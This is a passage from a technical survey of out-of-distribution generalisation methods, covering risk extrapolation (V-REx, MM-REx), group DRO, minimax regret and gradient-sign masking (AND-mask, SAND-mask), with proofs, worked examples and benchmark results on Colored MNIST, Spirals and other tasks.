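Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, reach a similar conclusion about V-REx more generally. They use a technique from the physics of phase transitions to expand each training objective for models that rely only slightly on a shortcut. Their analysis predicts that V-REx continuously reduces reliance on the shortcut without eliminating it, and that group DRO reduces it at first but may then plateau. Experiments with simple two-layer models and small neural networks showed both patterns. The penalties also began to damage the useful feature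 at lower strengths when each environment had 256 training examples instead of 8,192. Small samples differ by chance, and the penalties act on those differences as well as on real ones.

### Results on Colored MNIST

Krueger and colleagues ran the real task with the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues, changing only the penalty.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
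| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| Trained on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

As expected from the arithmetic, Group DRO has the highest training accuracy of all the methods but fails on the test images almost as badly as ERM. MM-REx, which differs from Group DRO only in the sign of some weights, gains 44 points. The results of the three methods with an invariance penalty are too close to rank, given the spread between runs.

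Krueger and colleagues also trained networks with different values of β. The network with β = 100 had the lowest worst-case training risk, so group DRO would have selected it. Larger penalties made the risks more equal and the results in other environments more consistent, but also raised the training risks.

A note to the paper's table flags results obtained by tuning on the test set. High scores of that kind show that good settings exist, but not that a developer who has only the training environments could find them. When Krueger and colleagues chose the settings on held-out training data instead, V-REx scored 52.1% on the task and ERM 52.0%, averaged over tests on each of the three environments.

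### Control tasks with a spurious signal

Krueger and colleagues also tested the penalty on simulated robots that learn by trial and error, using tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The robot's controller normally receives the state of the simulation, such as positions and speeds. In the modified tasks, it receives a noisy version of the state and noise-free copies of one or two of the state's components. These copies are multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test environment.

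While learning to act, the controller also learns to predict its next three rewards from its observations and its next three actions. The copies contain no noise, so they predict the reward better, but the meaning of a given value depends on the environment. A controller that relies on them will misread them at test time. The copies play the same role as colour in Colored MNIST.

V-REx did better than IRM and ERM on the two tasks in the main comparison, making a figure walk and spinning an object with a finger, over ten runs each. Krueger and colleagues had chosen the penalty weight and when to increase it on another task, swinging up a pole on a cart. The objection about tuning therefore applies less to this result than to the Colored MNIST scores, although two tasks are not many.

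The geometry of the risk plane also doesn't cover this experiment's test environment. No weighted combination of the two training distributions, even with negative weights, produces copies multiplied by 3, so the test environment is outside the set that MM-REx would cover at any λ_min. If equal risks help here, it is because they discourage the controller from using the copies at all.

Results on financial data were less encouraging. The task was to predict from 37 published indicators whether a company's value would rise or fall the following year, with each year from 2014 to 2018 as an environment. Across 20 ways of dividing the years into training, validation and test sets, average accuracy was 54.6% for ERM, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for REx. The differences were not statistically significant.

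### Equal risk as a standard of fairness

Fairness researchers had already proposed equalizing risks across groups of people, such as men and women, so that a model would perform equally well for each group. As Krueger and colleagues note, one proposed measure of unfairness is the absolute difference between two groups' risks, which is the MM-REx penalty when the two groups are the environments.

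In that work, equality between the known groups is the goal, whereas REx uses equality as a means to good predictions in an unseen environment. The distinction matters because negative weights can reward a higher loss where the model already does best. Making the model worse for the group it serves best narrows the gap between groups but helps neither. In REx, a higher loss in an easy training environment can be worth accepting if it stops the model from using a spurious feature, but only results in new environments can justify it.

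### Extensions and later uses

In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) apply both REx formulas to IRMv1's penalties instead of the risks. They argue that if the training environments are too similar, IRMv1's penalty can be small in all of them but large in a new one. Extrapolating the penalty is meant to make up for the missing variety.

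Applying extrapolation to IRMv1's penalty takes one modification. Extrapolation relies on quantities that are linear in the distribution, but the penalty is the square of an average gradient, which is not linear. Yoshida and Slavakis instead square each example's gradient before averaging, which gives an upper bound on the original penalty. They report better accuracy than existing variants of IRM on synthetic data and four image datasets.

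The modification has a side effect, which can be seen in the two-bit task. IRMv1's penalty is zero for the shape predictor because its errors in the two directions cancel. The new penalty takes squares first, so the errors can't cancel, and it equals 0.19 in each environment. Because the two values are equal, they add nothing to the variance term, but the objective also includes their sum. Minimizing that sum pushes the model towards less confident predictions even when it uses only shape.

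*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the variance penalty, but without environment labels. During training, it computes an average internal representation for each class and scores each image by how much closer it is to its own class's average than to the other's. In low-scoring images, the shortcut tends to point to the wrong label, as with a water bird on land. The low-scoring and high-scoring halves of the training images serve as the two environments.

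They also prove a bound that connects the variance penalty with group DRO. With K environments, the largest risk is at most the mean risk plus √((K − 1) · Var). A model with low mean risk and low variance therefore can't have a very high risk in any training environment. If the inferred environments resemble the real groups closely enough, a version of the bound also holds for those groups.

ProME raised average accuracy on the worst group to 87.0%, from 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the method also refits the network's last layer on validation images with group labels and uses the results to choose between versions of the network.

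*RVPO* (2026), from Apple, describes a similar penalty for language models that learn from several reward signals at once, such as correct structure and clinical accuracy. This penalty applies to the variance between one model's scores on different objectives, so it resembles V-REx only in form. Choosing the penalty weight is also difficult here. On medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter model alternately improved and worsened as the weight increased, although each setting had only one training run.

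In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) tested REx, IRM and IGA on regression problems, where the answer is a number instead of a class. They turned MNIST digits into blocks of material, stiff where the digit is and soft elsewhere, and trained networks to predict how much energy a block stores when stretched. The environments differ in how stiff the digit is, among other things. In most cases the methods that use environments did better than ERM, but Yuan and colleagues conclude that the field needs methods that work under more kinds of shift.

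*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) minimises the largest risk across environments, without negative weights, for random forests, which combine many decision trees. In one variant the risk is the regret, meaning how much worse the model does in an environment than the best predictor for that environment. The paper proves a guarantee for this variant on unseen test distributions. REx penalises a model for noise that no predictor could remove, and measuring regret avoids this. Regret wouldn't help with Colored MNIST, because no rule does better than colour in either training environment. The colour rule's regret is therefore zero in both, while the shape rule's is 0.15 in one and 0.05 in the other.

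## When equal risks find the causes of the label, and when they mislead

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contains two theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, a predictor with equal risks has to use the causes of the label and ignore everything else. One assumption is that the label is equally hard to predict in every environment. When that fails, REx can select a worse predictor over the right one.

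### Causes, effects and interventions

A **structural causal model** is a set of rules, one for each variable. Each rule computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of each other. The small example from the first section, with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ of the label Y, becomes

X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + N_Y, X₂ = Y + N₂.

An **intervention** replaces one or more of the rules and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, do(X₂ = 5) cuts the link from Y to X₂ and fixes X₂ at 5. Milder interventions add a constant to a variable or change the size of its noise. Each intervention produces a new distribution, and therefore a new environment.

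As long as no intervention changes the rule for Y, that rule holds in every environment. The causal predictor is the same rule without the noise, which in this example is X₁.

Krueger and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. The inputs include all the direct causes of Y.
2. The environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, so the rule for Y, including its noise, never changes.
3. Y is equally hard to predict at every input. In other words, the lowest achievable expected loss is the same for every x.

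To see why the last one matters, suppose animals are harder to recognise in night photographs, even for a perfect model. The perfect model then has a higher risk at camera locations with more night photographs, so a penalty on unequal risks counts against it.

### Why three interventions per input are enough

Theorem 1 covers linear models with squared error. Let Y = γ₁X₁ + … + γ_dX_d + ε, and let the predictor use coefficients β₁, …, β_d. If its risks are equal across a set of environments that includes three different do-interventions on each input, then every β_i equals γ_i. The proof is short:

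1. Write α_i = γ_i − β_i for the mistake in each coefficient. The prediction error is then Σ_i α_iX_i + ε.
2. Suppose some of the α_i are not zero. Among those inputs, pick one, X_j, that has no effect on any of the others.
3. Set X_j to x. The rest of the error, S = Σ_{i≠j} α_iX_i + ε, keeps its distribution, so the risk is α_j²x² + 2α_jE[S]x + E[S²].
4. This is a quadratic in x, and a quadratic takes any given value at no more than two points. Three different values of x therefore can't all give the same risk, which contradicts the assumption of equal risks. Every α_i must be zero.

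Two interventions would not be enough for this argument. In the small example, let N₁ and N_Y have variance 1, so that Y has variance 2, and consider the predictor 0.5X₂. Under do(X₂ = x) its risk is 2 + 0.25x², which is 2.25 at both x = 1 and x = −1. A third intervention at x = 2 rules out this predictor, because its risk there is 3. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 in all three environments.

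Invariant causal prediction, an older method, requires the whole distribution of errors to match across environments. Theorem 1 requires only the average squared error to match, but for ten inputs it also requires thirty environments, each with one variable set to a known value.

In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) reduce the number of environments needed by using a fact that the proof above ignores. REx looks for the lowest risk among predictors with equal risks across environments, so it won't choose one that does worse than the causal predictor. They also consider gentler interventions. If an environment adds a constant z to X_j, and the inputs had mean zero before, an error of α_j in the coefficient on X_j raises the risk by α_j²z² compared with the unmodified environment. One such environment per input is enough, and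 only inputs that are effects of Y need one. The other inputs need only vary enough for ordinary regression to tell them apart.

Eastwood and colleagues also state that a single do-intervention per input is enough. This works when Y has only one effect among the inputs, but it can fail with two. Suppose Y has variance 1 and no observed causes, and each of two effects equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Predicting Y as 0.533 times the sum of the two effects gives a risk of 0.573, both in the unmodified environment and when an intervention sets either effect to 0.5. The causal predictor ignores both effects and has a risk of 1, so the search for the lowest equal risk picks the wrong predictor. Their main theorem still holds, because it assumes directly that no such solution exists.

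### The general theorem

Theorem 2 replaces the linear model with any predictor that outputs probabilities, and it allows any loss whose expected value is lowest only when those probabilities are the true ones. If the environments are all possible interventions on the inputs, then the predictor with the lowest risk among those with equal risks across environments must match the causal rule at every input.

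The causal rule has the same risk in every environment, because the rule holds in all of them and the label is equally hard to predict at every input. Suppose another predictor gives different probabilities at some input x. In the environment do(X = x), every example has that input, so the other predictor has a higher risk there than the causal rule. If the other predictor's risk is also the same in every environment, then it is higher than the causal rule's in all of them.

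The argument uses a separate environment for every possible input. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that this set is "uncountably infinite" and offer the theorem only as insight into how equal risks relate to causes. They add that ERM would not generally find the causal rule even with all those environments, because the rule it learns depends on the share of the data from each one.

### When one environment is noisier

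Let Y = X + noise, with no spurious feature at all. A predictor with slope b has the risk

(1 − b)² · E[X²] + noise variance.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| E[X²] | 4 | 1 |
| Noise variance | 1 | 2 |
| Risk at slope 1 (the true slope) | 1 | 2 |
| Risk at slope 0.42 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The true slope, 1, gives the lowest possible risk in each environment, but the two risks differ. A slope of 0.42 makes them equal by raising the risk a lot in environment 1 and slightly in environment 2. A slope of 1.58 does the same by overshooting. Under V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the risks, the best slope moves away from 1 once the penalty weight β exceeds 3.3. The solution below 1 is 0.53 at β = 10 and 0.43 at β = 100.

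In this example, the flat risk plane has no advantage further out either. From environment 1 to environment 2, E[X²] falls by 3 and the noise variance rises by 1. Another third of a step in that direction brings E[X²] to zero and the noise variance to 2.33, and no real environment can lie beyond that point. The true slope's risk therefore never exceeds 2.33 in any real environment along this line, and slope 0.42 is never better. Group DRO keeps the true slope of 1, but MM-REx moves away from it when λ_min falls below −1/3, which is exactly when its set starts to include mixtures with a negative E[X²].

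IRM also accepts slope 1, because the best prediction from X is X itself in both environments. IRM compares which slope minimizes the risk in each environment, and unequal noise doesn't change that slope. It changes only the risk values, which are what REx compares.

REx can go further wrong when the inputs include an effect of Y. In the model with X₁ and X₂, let the three noise variances be σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂². A predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ has the risk

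(b₁ + b₂ − 1)²σ₁² + (b₂ − 1)²σ_Y² + b₂²σ₂².

If only σ₂² differs between environments, equal risks require b₂ = 0, and the lowest-risk predictor with b₂ = 0 is the causal one. If only σ_Y² differs, equal risks require b₂ = 1, and the lowest-risk predictor with b₂ = 1 uses X₂ alone. With enough environments in which σ₂² and σ_Y² vary independently, no predictor has equal risks.

The variances in the first section don't meet this condition. There, σ₁² and σ_Y² were both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other, with σ₂² = 1. Predicting from X₁ alone has risks of 10 and 20, while predicting from X₂ alone has a risk of 1 in both environments. ERM already put more than 90% of the weight on X₂, and a large variance penalty moves the rest to X₂ too.

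Eastwood and colleagues defend this outcome when the goal is stable performance rather than finding the causes of Y. If the noise in Y can grow without limit, so can the causal predictor's risk, while the risk of predicting from X₂ stays at σ₂². This is a sensible reason to use X₂ only if nobody expects an intervention on X₂.

### The linear experiments

Krueger and colleagues tested the same kind of model on the linear tasks of Arjovsky and colleagues, with seven runs per setting. They measured the average squared difference between the true and estimated weights, where the true weight on non-causal inputs is zero.

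| Error in the estimated weights | IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise equal: causal inputs | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Label noise equal: non-causal inputs | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Label noise unequal: causal inputs | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Label noise unequal: non-causal inputs | 0.10 | 19.2 |
| Label noise unequal, inputs that mix causes and effects: causal part | 0.04 | 7.8 |

REx did about as well as IRM on the tasks with equal label noise, including those with hidden common causes. With unequal noise, it put large weights on the effects of the label, as the algebra predicts.

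They also tried subtracting the variance of Y in each environment from the risk, to allow for different noise levels, but this didn't work. Even with equal noise, the error on the causal weights rose from 0.001 to 0.816. The slope example suggests that the subtraction removes too much, because the variance of Y includes the part that X explains. At slope 1 the adjusted risks are still unequal, at 1 − 5 = −4 and 2 − 3 = −1. They become equal at slope 0, where the predictor ignores X.

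### Subtracting the best achievable risk

Subtracting the lowest risk that any allowed predictor can reach in the environment works better. It gives the regret from the previous section:

Regret_e(f) = R_e(f) − min_g R_e(g).

In the slope example, the regrets are 4(1 − b)² and (1 − b)², and both are zero at the true slope.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposed minimising the largest regret instead of the largest risk. It illustrates the difference with two distributions, one that always produces 0.1 and one that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate the mean, choosing only between 0.3 and 0.6.

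| | Risk on the constant | Risk on the coin flip | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Estimate 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest risk gives an estimate of 0.6, because the coin flip has a risk of at least 0.25 whatever the estimate. Minimising the largest regret gives 0.3, which is much better on the constant and only slightly worse on the coin flip.

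The regret criterion can also lead to a bad choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three candidates and two distributions. Candidate A has risks of 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.9 on the second, B has risks of barely above 0.5 and 0.4, and C has risks of 0 and 1. Regret on the first distribution is measured against C's risk of 0, so A and B both have their largest regret there. The criterion therefore favors A because its risk on the first distribution is slightly lower than B's, even though its risk on the second is much higher.

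Freni and colleagues point out that regret removes exactly the noise only if the allowed predictors include the true regression function of every environment. With a simpler class of predictors, the subtraction also removes part of the error from the model's failure to fit. The guarantee they prove covers mixtures of the training environments, as group DRO's does. If the distribution of inputs is the same in every environment, it also covers environments whose regression function is a weighted average of the training ones. This extension holds for regret even when noise differs between environments, but can fail for squared error.

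The lowest risk in each environment is usually unknown, and *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) identifies this as the main obstacle to minimising the largest regret. It typically has to be estimated by training a separate model for each environment, and any error in the estimate becomes an error in that environment's regret. The algorithm that Agarwal and Zhang analyse takes time proportional to the number of distributions and to the square of the number of examples. They bound the gap between the largest regret and the best possible, and this bound shrinks as 1/√n with n examples, or as 1/n for squared error and a convex class of predictors.

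*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) adds that the maximum over groups makes the objective non-smooth, which complicates gradient methods. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that, in a related setting where unlabelled data from the test environment are available, adding general convex constraints about that environment can make the problem NP-hard. That paper instead scores a predictor by its improvement over always predicting zero. For squared error, this means subtracting E[Y²] from the risk, nearly the same correction that failed in REx. Subtracting E[Y²] does work in a worst-case objective. In the slope example, the largest adjusted risk is lowest at slope 1, even though the adjusted risks are equal only at slopes 0 and 2.

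*Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance* (2024) divides each squared error by the variance that the model predicts for that input. This suits data such as counts, where the noise grows with the mean in a known way. It would not help if the noise level changed between environments for reasons unrelated to the mean.

Regret can't identify the causes of the label, because the best predictor in an environment can also use the label's effects. Regret doesn't help with Colored MNIST for the same reason. In the example with variances of 10 and 20, predicting from X₁ alone has regrets of 9.09 and 19.05, while predicting from X₂ alone has regrets of 0.09 and 0.05. To favour X₁, regret would have to be measured against the best risk achievable from the causes alone, and computing that requires already knowing the causes. Agarwal and Zhang interpret IRM as a limit on regret in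 each environment. This limit protects X₁ only if the comparison is with other classifiers on the same features, as in IRM's original definition.

### How many environments, and how much data

REx uses only one number from each environment, its risk. Setting the risks of m environments equal gives m − 1 equations for the d coefficients of a linear predictor with d inputs. With few environments and many inputs, these equations usually have infinitely many solutions. Even the slope example, with one equation and one coefficient, had two solutions, and both were wrong.

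Most recent theory concerns stricter kinds of invariance, which require the relation between the chosen features and the label, not just the risk, to match across environments. Even these can fail when there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a setting in which a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy IRM's condition if there are no more environments than spurious dimensions. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a matching threshold for recovering the invariant features. If k of d dimensions are invariant, its general condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. Fewer can be enough when the spurious features vary in only a few directions, but if the environments are too alike, no amount of data helps.

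The environments also have to differ in ways that separate true predictors from spurious ones. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives sufficient conditions: leaving out a true predictor or adding a spurious one breaks the invariance, and a spurious predictor never exactly makes up for a missing true one. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples with two inputs and two environments in which both the first input alone and the pair of inputs are invariant. Adding a third environment leaves only the pair invariant in one example and only the first input in another, so no fixed preference for small or large sets would pick the right set in both examples.

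*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that part of the ambiguity cannot be removed. The direct causes of Y form an invariant set, and adding any inputs that are not downstream of Y gives another. The direct causes are therefore at best the smallest invariant set, and only under two conditions on the environments. This matters less for prediction than for causal discovery, because the extra inputs do not harm prediction once the model has the causes.

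Methods that use more than one number per environment can work with far fewer environments, under their own assumptions. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) recovers the whole causal graph from one base environment and two others, if the graph has no cycles and the noise terms can be computed from the variables. In *Beyond identifiability* (2026), the required number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables.

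The theorems about equal risks assume unlimited data in each environment. Eastwood and colleagues note that only approximate versions hold for finite samples. In a rough calculation with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and 1,000 examples per environment, the measured risks of the causal predictor in two environments typically differ by about 0.06 through chance alone. If one environment shifts X_j by 1, an error of 0.25 in the coefficient of X_j changes the risk by 0.25², which is also about 0.06, so the comparison can barely detect it. Because the change in risk depends on the square of the error, detecting an error half as large takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in ordinary regression.

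## The AND-mask: updating only where gradients agree in sign

REx compares environments only by their risks, one number each. A gradient has a component for every weight in the network, so it shows in much more detail how two environments differ. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) uses this detail in the **AND-mask**, which updates a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in enough environments.

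### Averaging as a logical OR

Parascandolo and colleagues give the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner of the first book drew red arrows showing the right moves, and a previous owner of the second wrote in the solutions by hand. A student could solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and reading the notes, but would be unable to solve the puzzles in a third, unmarked book. Neither trick works in both books, so a student limited to methods that work in both would have to learn chess.

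Ordinary training has no such limit. Suppose a weight detects arrows. Its gradient is large in the first environment and zero in the second, so the average is half the first gradient, and ERM still changes the weight. The model learns a pattern if it helps in either environment, which is why Parascandolo and colleagues compare averaging to a logical OR. The model can end up with a different shortcut for each environment and a low loss on the pooled data. Training ends when the loss is low, so if the shortcuts are quicker to learn than the real rule, the model may never learn that rule. With a logical AND, the model would learn only patterns that help in both environments.

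### The inconsistency score

To define a patchwork precisely, take the final weights θ* and one environment e. Let N_e be the connected region of weights around θ* where the risk in e stays within ε of its value at θ*. Judged only on data from e, all the models in this region are about equally good. The inconsistency score is the largest gap between the risk in e and the risk in another environment e′ anywhere in the region, for the worst pair of environments:

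I(θ*) = max_{e,e′} max_{θ ∈ N_e} |R_e′(θ) − R_e(θ)|.

A patchwork has a high score because the weights that read handwritten notes can change without affecting the results on the book with arrows, but the same changes ruin the results on the book with notes. The paper's title comes from the physicist David Deutsch's principle that good explanations are hard to vary.

Near a minimum that the environments share, the score depends on curvature. Parascandolo and colleagues assume that every risk is zero at θ* and that the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) is diagonal. Each weight then has its own curvature λ in each environment. If a weight has a curvature of 0.05 in environment A and 1 in environment B, moving it until A's risk reaches ε raises B's risk to 20ε.

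Curvatures of 0.05 and 1 have an average of 0.525, as would two curvatures of 0.525, so the average hides the conflict. The geometric mean is lower than the average whenever the curvatures differ, and here it is √(0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.22. Parascandolo and colleagues bound the score by 2ε times the square of a ratio, the product of the arithmetic means over all the weights divided by the product of the geometric means. The constant should be 4, not 2. With a single weight and curvatures of 1 and 9, the score is 8ε, which exceeds the published bound of 5.6ε. *Fishr* later extended the analysis to environments with unequal risks at θ*.

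### From curvatures to signs

In this quadratic model, a weight's gradient is its curvature times its distance from θ*. The geometric mean of the environments' gradients is therefore the geometric mean of the curvatures times the same distance. Updating with the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean slows training in directions where the curvatures differ.

The geometric mean is awkward to use in a real network. It is undefined when the gradients differ in sign, so Parascandolo and colleagues set it to zero there. A single zero gradient also makes the whole mean zero, so they allow some disagreement. Computing the mean requires logarithms, and common optimisers such as Adam rescale every component anyway, which discards most of the information in its size. The AND-mask therefore keeps only the pattern of zeros. It takes the ordinary average gradient and sets a component to zero when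 its signs disagree too much across environments.

The score motivates the AND-mask, but there is no proof that the mask lowers it. In the quadratic model used for the derivation, gradient descent moves each weight towards the same θ* in every environment, so the gradients always agree in sign. The mask therefore keeps every component, and training is the same as ERM, however much the curvatures differ. The mask has an effect only where gradients from different environments have opposite signs, which the model excludes.

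### The rule

With d environments, the mask keeps component j of the average gradient if

|Σ_e sign(g_e,j)| ≥ τd,

where g_e,j is that component in environment e and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. In other words, at least a share (1 + τ)/2 of the environments must agree.

If a gradient component has signs +, +, +, +, − across five environments, the signs sum to 3. The mask keeps the component at τ = 0.6, where the sum must be at least 3, and drops it at τ = 0.8, where the sum must be at least 4. Five nonzero signs can sum only to 1, 3 or 5 in absolute value, so any τ above 0.6 requires all five to agree. With two environments and nonzero signs, any τ above 0 requires both to agree.

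The rule ignores the gradients' magnitudes. If four of the gradients are +0.1 and the fifth is −1, the average is −0.12. At τ = 0.6 the mask keeps this component, and the weight moves in the direction that reduces the loss only in the fifth environment.

### Gradients that are pure noise

Suppose the environments have nothing in common, and every gradient component is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With n weights, the expected squared length of the average gradient is n/d, so doubling the number of environments halves it. If the mask requires all the signs to agree, a component survives with probability 2/2^d, and each additional environment halves that. For 3,000 weights the expected squared lengths are:

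| Environments | Average gradient | Masked gradient (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 133 |
| 10 | 300 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 150 | 0.004 |

Parascandolo and colleagues prove that the decline is also exponential for lower thresholds, if the share of environments that must agree stays fixed above one half. In their simulation with 3,000 weights and τ = 0.6, the masked gradient was always exactly zero with more than 100 environments.

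A strict mask also removes real signals. If a component's measured gradient has the right sign 90% of the time in each environment, all ten environments have the right sign 35% of the time, and all 32 only 3% of the time. With a threshold of 0.6, such a component instead survives more reliably as the number of environments grows. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) gives a bound for majority voting. If each of N examples has the right sign with probability p > ½, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²).

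### Spirals, random labels and CoinRun

The main test is an artificial task, later known as Spirals. Each input has 34 numbers. Two of them are the coordinates of a point on one of two interlocking spirals, and the spiral determines the label in every environment. The other 32 numbers are a shortcut. Each of the 32 training environments has its own random vector, which fills these numbers unchanged in one class and with its sign reversed in the other. A single straight boundary through the shortcut numbers separates all the training data, so the shortcut is far easier to learn than the spirals. At test time the shortcut numbers are random.

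Networks with the usual regularisers, such as dropout and penalties on large weights, did no better than chance on the test data. The AND-mask was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy, and it worked best with τ = 1. Without the mask, a network did not learn the spirals until there were 1,024 training environments.

The next experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The dataset isn't divided into environments, so Parascandolo and colleagues treated each image in a batch of 80 as a separate environment. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones, an ordinary network memorised them, but the AND-mask prevented this even with a low agreement threshold. With the correct labels, the masked network still learned and generalised.

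They then shuffled only 25% of the labels. The ordinary network memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then fell. With τ = 0.2, which requires the gradients of at least 48 of the 80 images to agree in sign, test accuracy rose slowly throughout training. On the mislabelled training images, the masked network matched the given label less often than chance because it predicted the correct class instead.

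Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, found a similar effect when they discarded the gradients of whole batches that differed too much in direction from the others. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, validation accuracy with 60% of the labels wrong was 39%, compared with 20% for averaging. With no added label errors, the gain was 0.2 percentage points. Both results are good evidence that requiring agreement limits memorisation. They don't show whether it helps in new environments, because the test images come from the same source as the training images.

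CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels that differ in background and layout but share the same physics. Parascandolo and colleagues trained a strong player on the full range of levels, then trained a second network to imitate its choices in 1,000 situations from each of 64 levels. They tested the second network on 2,000 situations, each from a different new level. Each training batch came from one level, so the mask compared signs over time, changing a weight only if a running average of its gradient's sign was far enough from zero. They ran 1,024 trials with the mask and 1,024 without, and the ten best masked runs had a lower test loss than the ten best ordinary runs. Because they picked the runs by test loss, this is weaker evidence than a result with settings chosen on the training levels.

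### When the shortcut differs only in strength

Each environment in Spirals has a different shortcut, whereas both training environments in Colored MNIST have the same shortcut and differ only in how reliable it is. This makes Colored MNIST much harder for the AND-mask.

The two-bit version shows why. The model's output is s times the shape bit plus c times the colour bit, with both weights starting at zero and squared error as before. The initial gradient for c is −0.8 in the 90% environment and −0.6 in the 80% environment. Both are negative, so the mask lets training increase c. The signs differ only once the model already relies heavily on colour. With small steps, training stops at about s = 0.30 and c = 0.51, compared with 0.29 and 0.60 under ERM. Colour still outweighs shape, so the model is right on only 10% of test images.

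Treating every image as an environment would be worse. At the first step, 75% of the images agree on the gradient for shape and 85% on the gradient for colour. A threshold of 0.6 requires 80% agreement, so the mask would block shape and keep colour. Parascandolo and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of invariance is stricter than IRM's. They argue that a single dataset can be enough to tell cows from grass, because every picture of a cow contains the cow but only, say, 80% contain grass. They add that if some pictures labelled "cow" contained no cow, the mask might start to discard the features of cows. The deliberate label noise in Colored MNIST has this effect on shape.

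### Dead zones and softer masks

*SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) studied where the AND-mask fails. With five environments, a weight's gradients can have 32 combinations of signs, and at τ = 1 the mask lets the weight change only in the two where all the signs agree. Training can stall far from a good solution in "dead zones", regions where the mask blocks the updates. Parascandolo and colleagues had proved that masked training eventually reaches a point where the masked gradient is close to zero, but it is also close to zero in a dead zone.

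In practice, the AND-mask relies on momentum. Optimisers with momentum follow a running average of past gradients, so a weight keeps moving for a while after the mask has set its current gradient to zero. When Shahtalebi and colleagues turned momentum off, the AND-mask failed on Spirals. Its results also varied with the initial weights and got worse with noise in the spiral coordinates, since a tiny gradient can change sign and block an update.

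The **SAND-mask** replaces the yes-or-no decision with a weight between 0 and 1:

m = max(0, tanh((|average sign| − τ)/σ²)),

where σ² is the variance of the gradients across environments divided by the square of their mean. Similar magnitudes make σ² small, which pushes m towards 1. In the example with four gradients of +0.1 and one of −1, σ² is 13.4, so at τ = 0.4 the mask is 0.015 and almost blocks the misleading update.

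The formula is zero wherever the AND-mask with the same τ is zero, and at τ = 1 it is zero everywhere, so it does not shrink the dead zones by itself. The improvement has to come from using a lower τ and relying on σ² to filter out the rest. Shahtalebi and colleagues tested both masks on Spirals with 16 environments.

| Test accuracy on Spirals (%) | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on test environment |
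|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.8 | 94.2 |
| IRM | 54.7 | 89.0 |
| AND-mask | 88.0 | 97.25 |
| SAND-mask | 49.2 | 91.1 |

The right-hand column shows that ERM can learn the spirals with suitable settings. The AND-mask's advantage is that a developer can find good settings without the test data. The SAND-mask loses nearly all of this advantage, though it did better than the AND-mask on Colored MNIST when tuned on the test environment. Shahtalebi and colleagues point out that neither mask adds a penalty to the loss, so when the environments already agree well, minimizing the training loss can still move the model towards a worse solution.

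Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery*, proposed another way to avoid dead zones. Their Agr-Sum method adds up the gradient components whose signs agree across all environments and sets the others to zero, much like the AND-mask at τ = 1. Agr-Rand instead gives the other components small random values, so that no weight stays frozen. They compared both with PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning that removes only the part of one gradient that directly opposes another.

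On PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, average accuracy on the unseen style was 63.9% for ordinary training, 65.8% for Agr-Sum, 65.3% for Agr-Rand and 63.8% for PCGrad. The random values brought no gain over zeros, so frozen weights were probably not a serious problem there. The optimiser was Adam, which has momentum. In a control experiment, Mansilla and colleagues applied the same methods to three batches from a single style at each step, and accuracy was lower for three of the four unseen styles. The gain therefore comes at least partly from agreement between environments, and not just from more cautious training.

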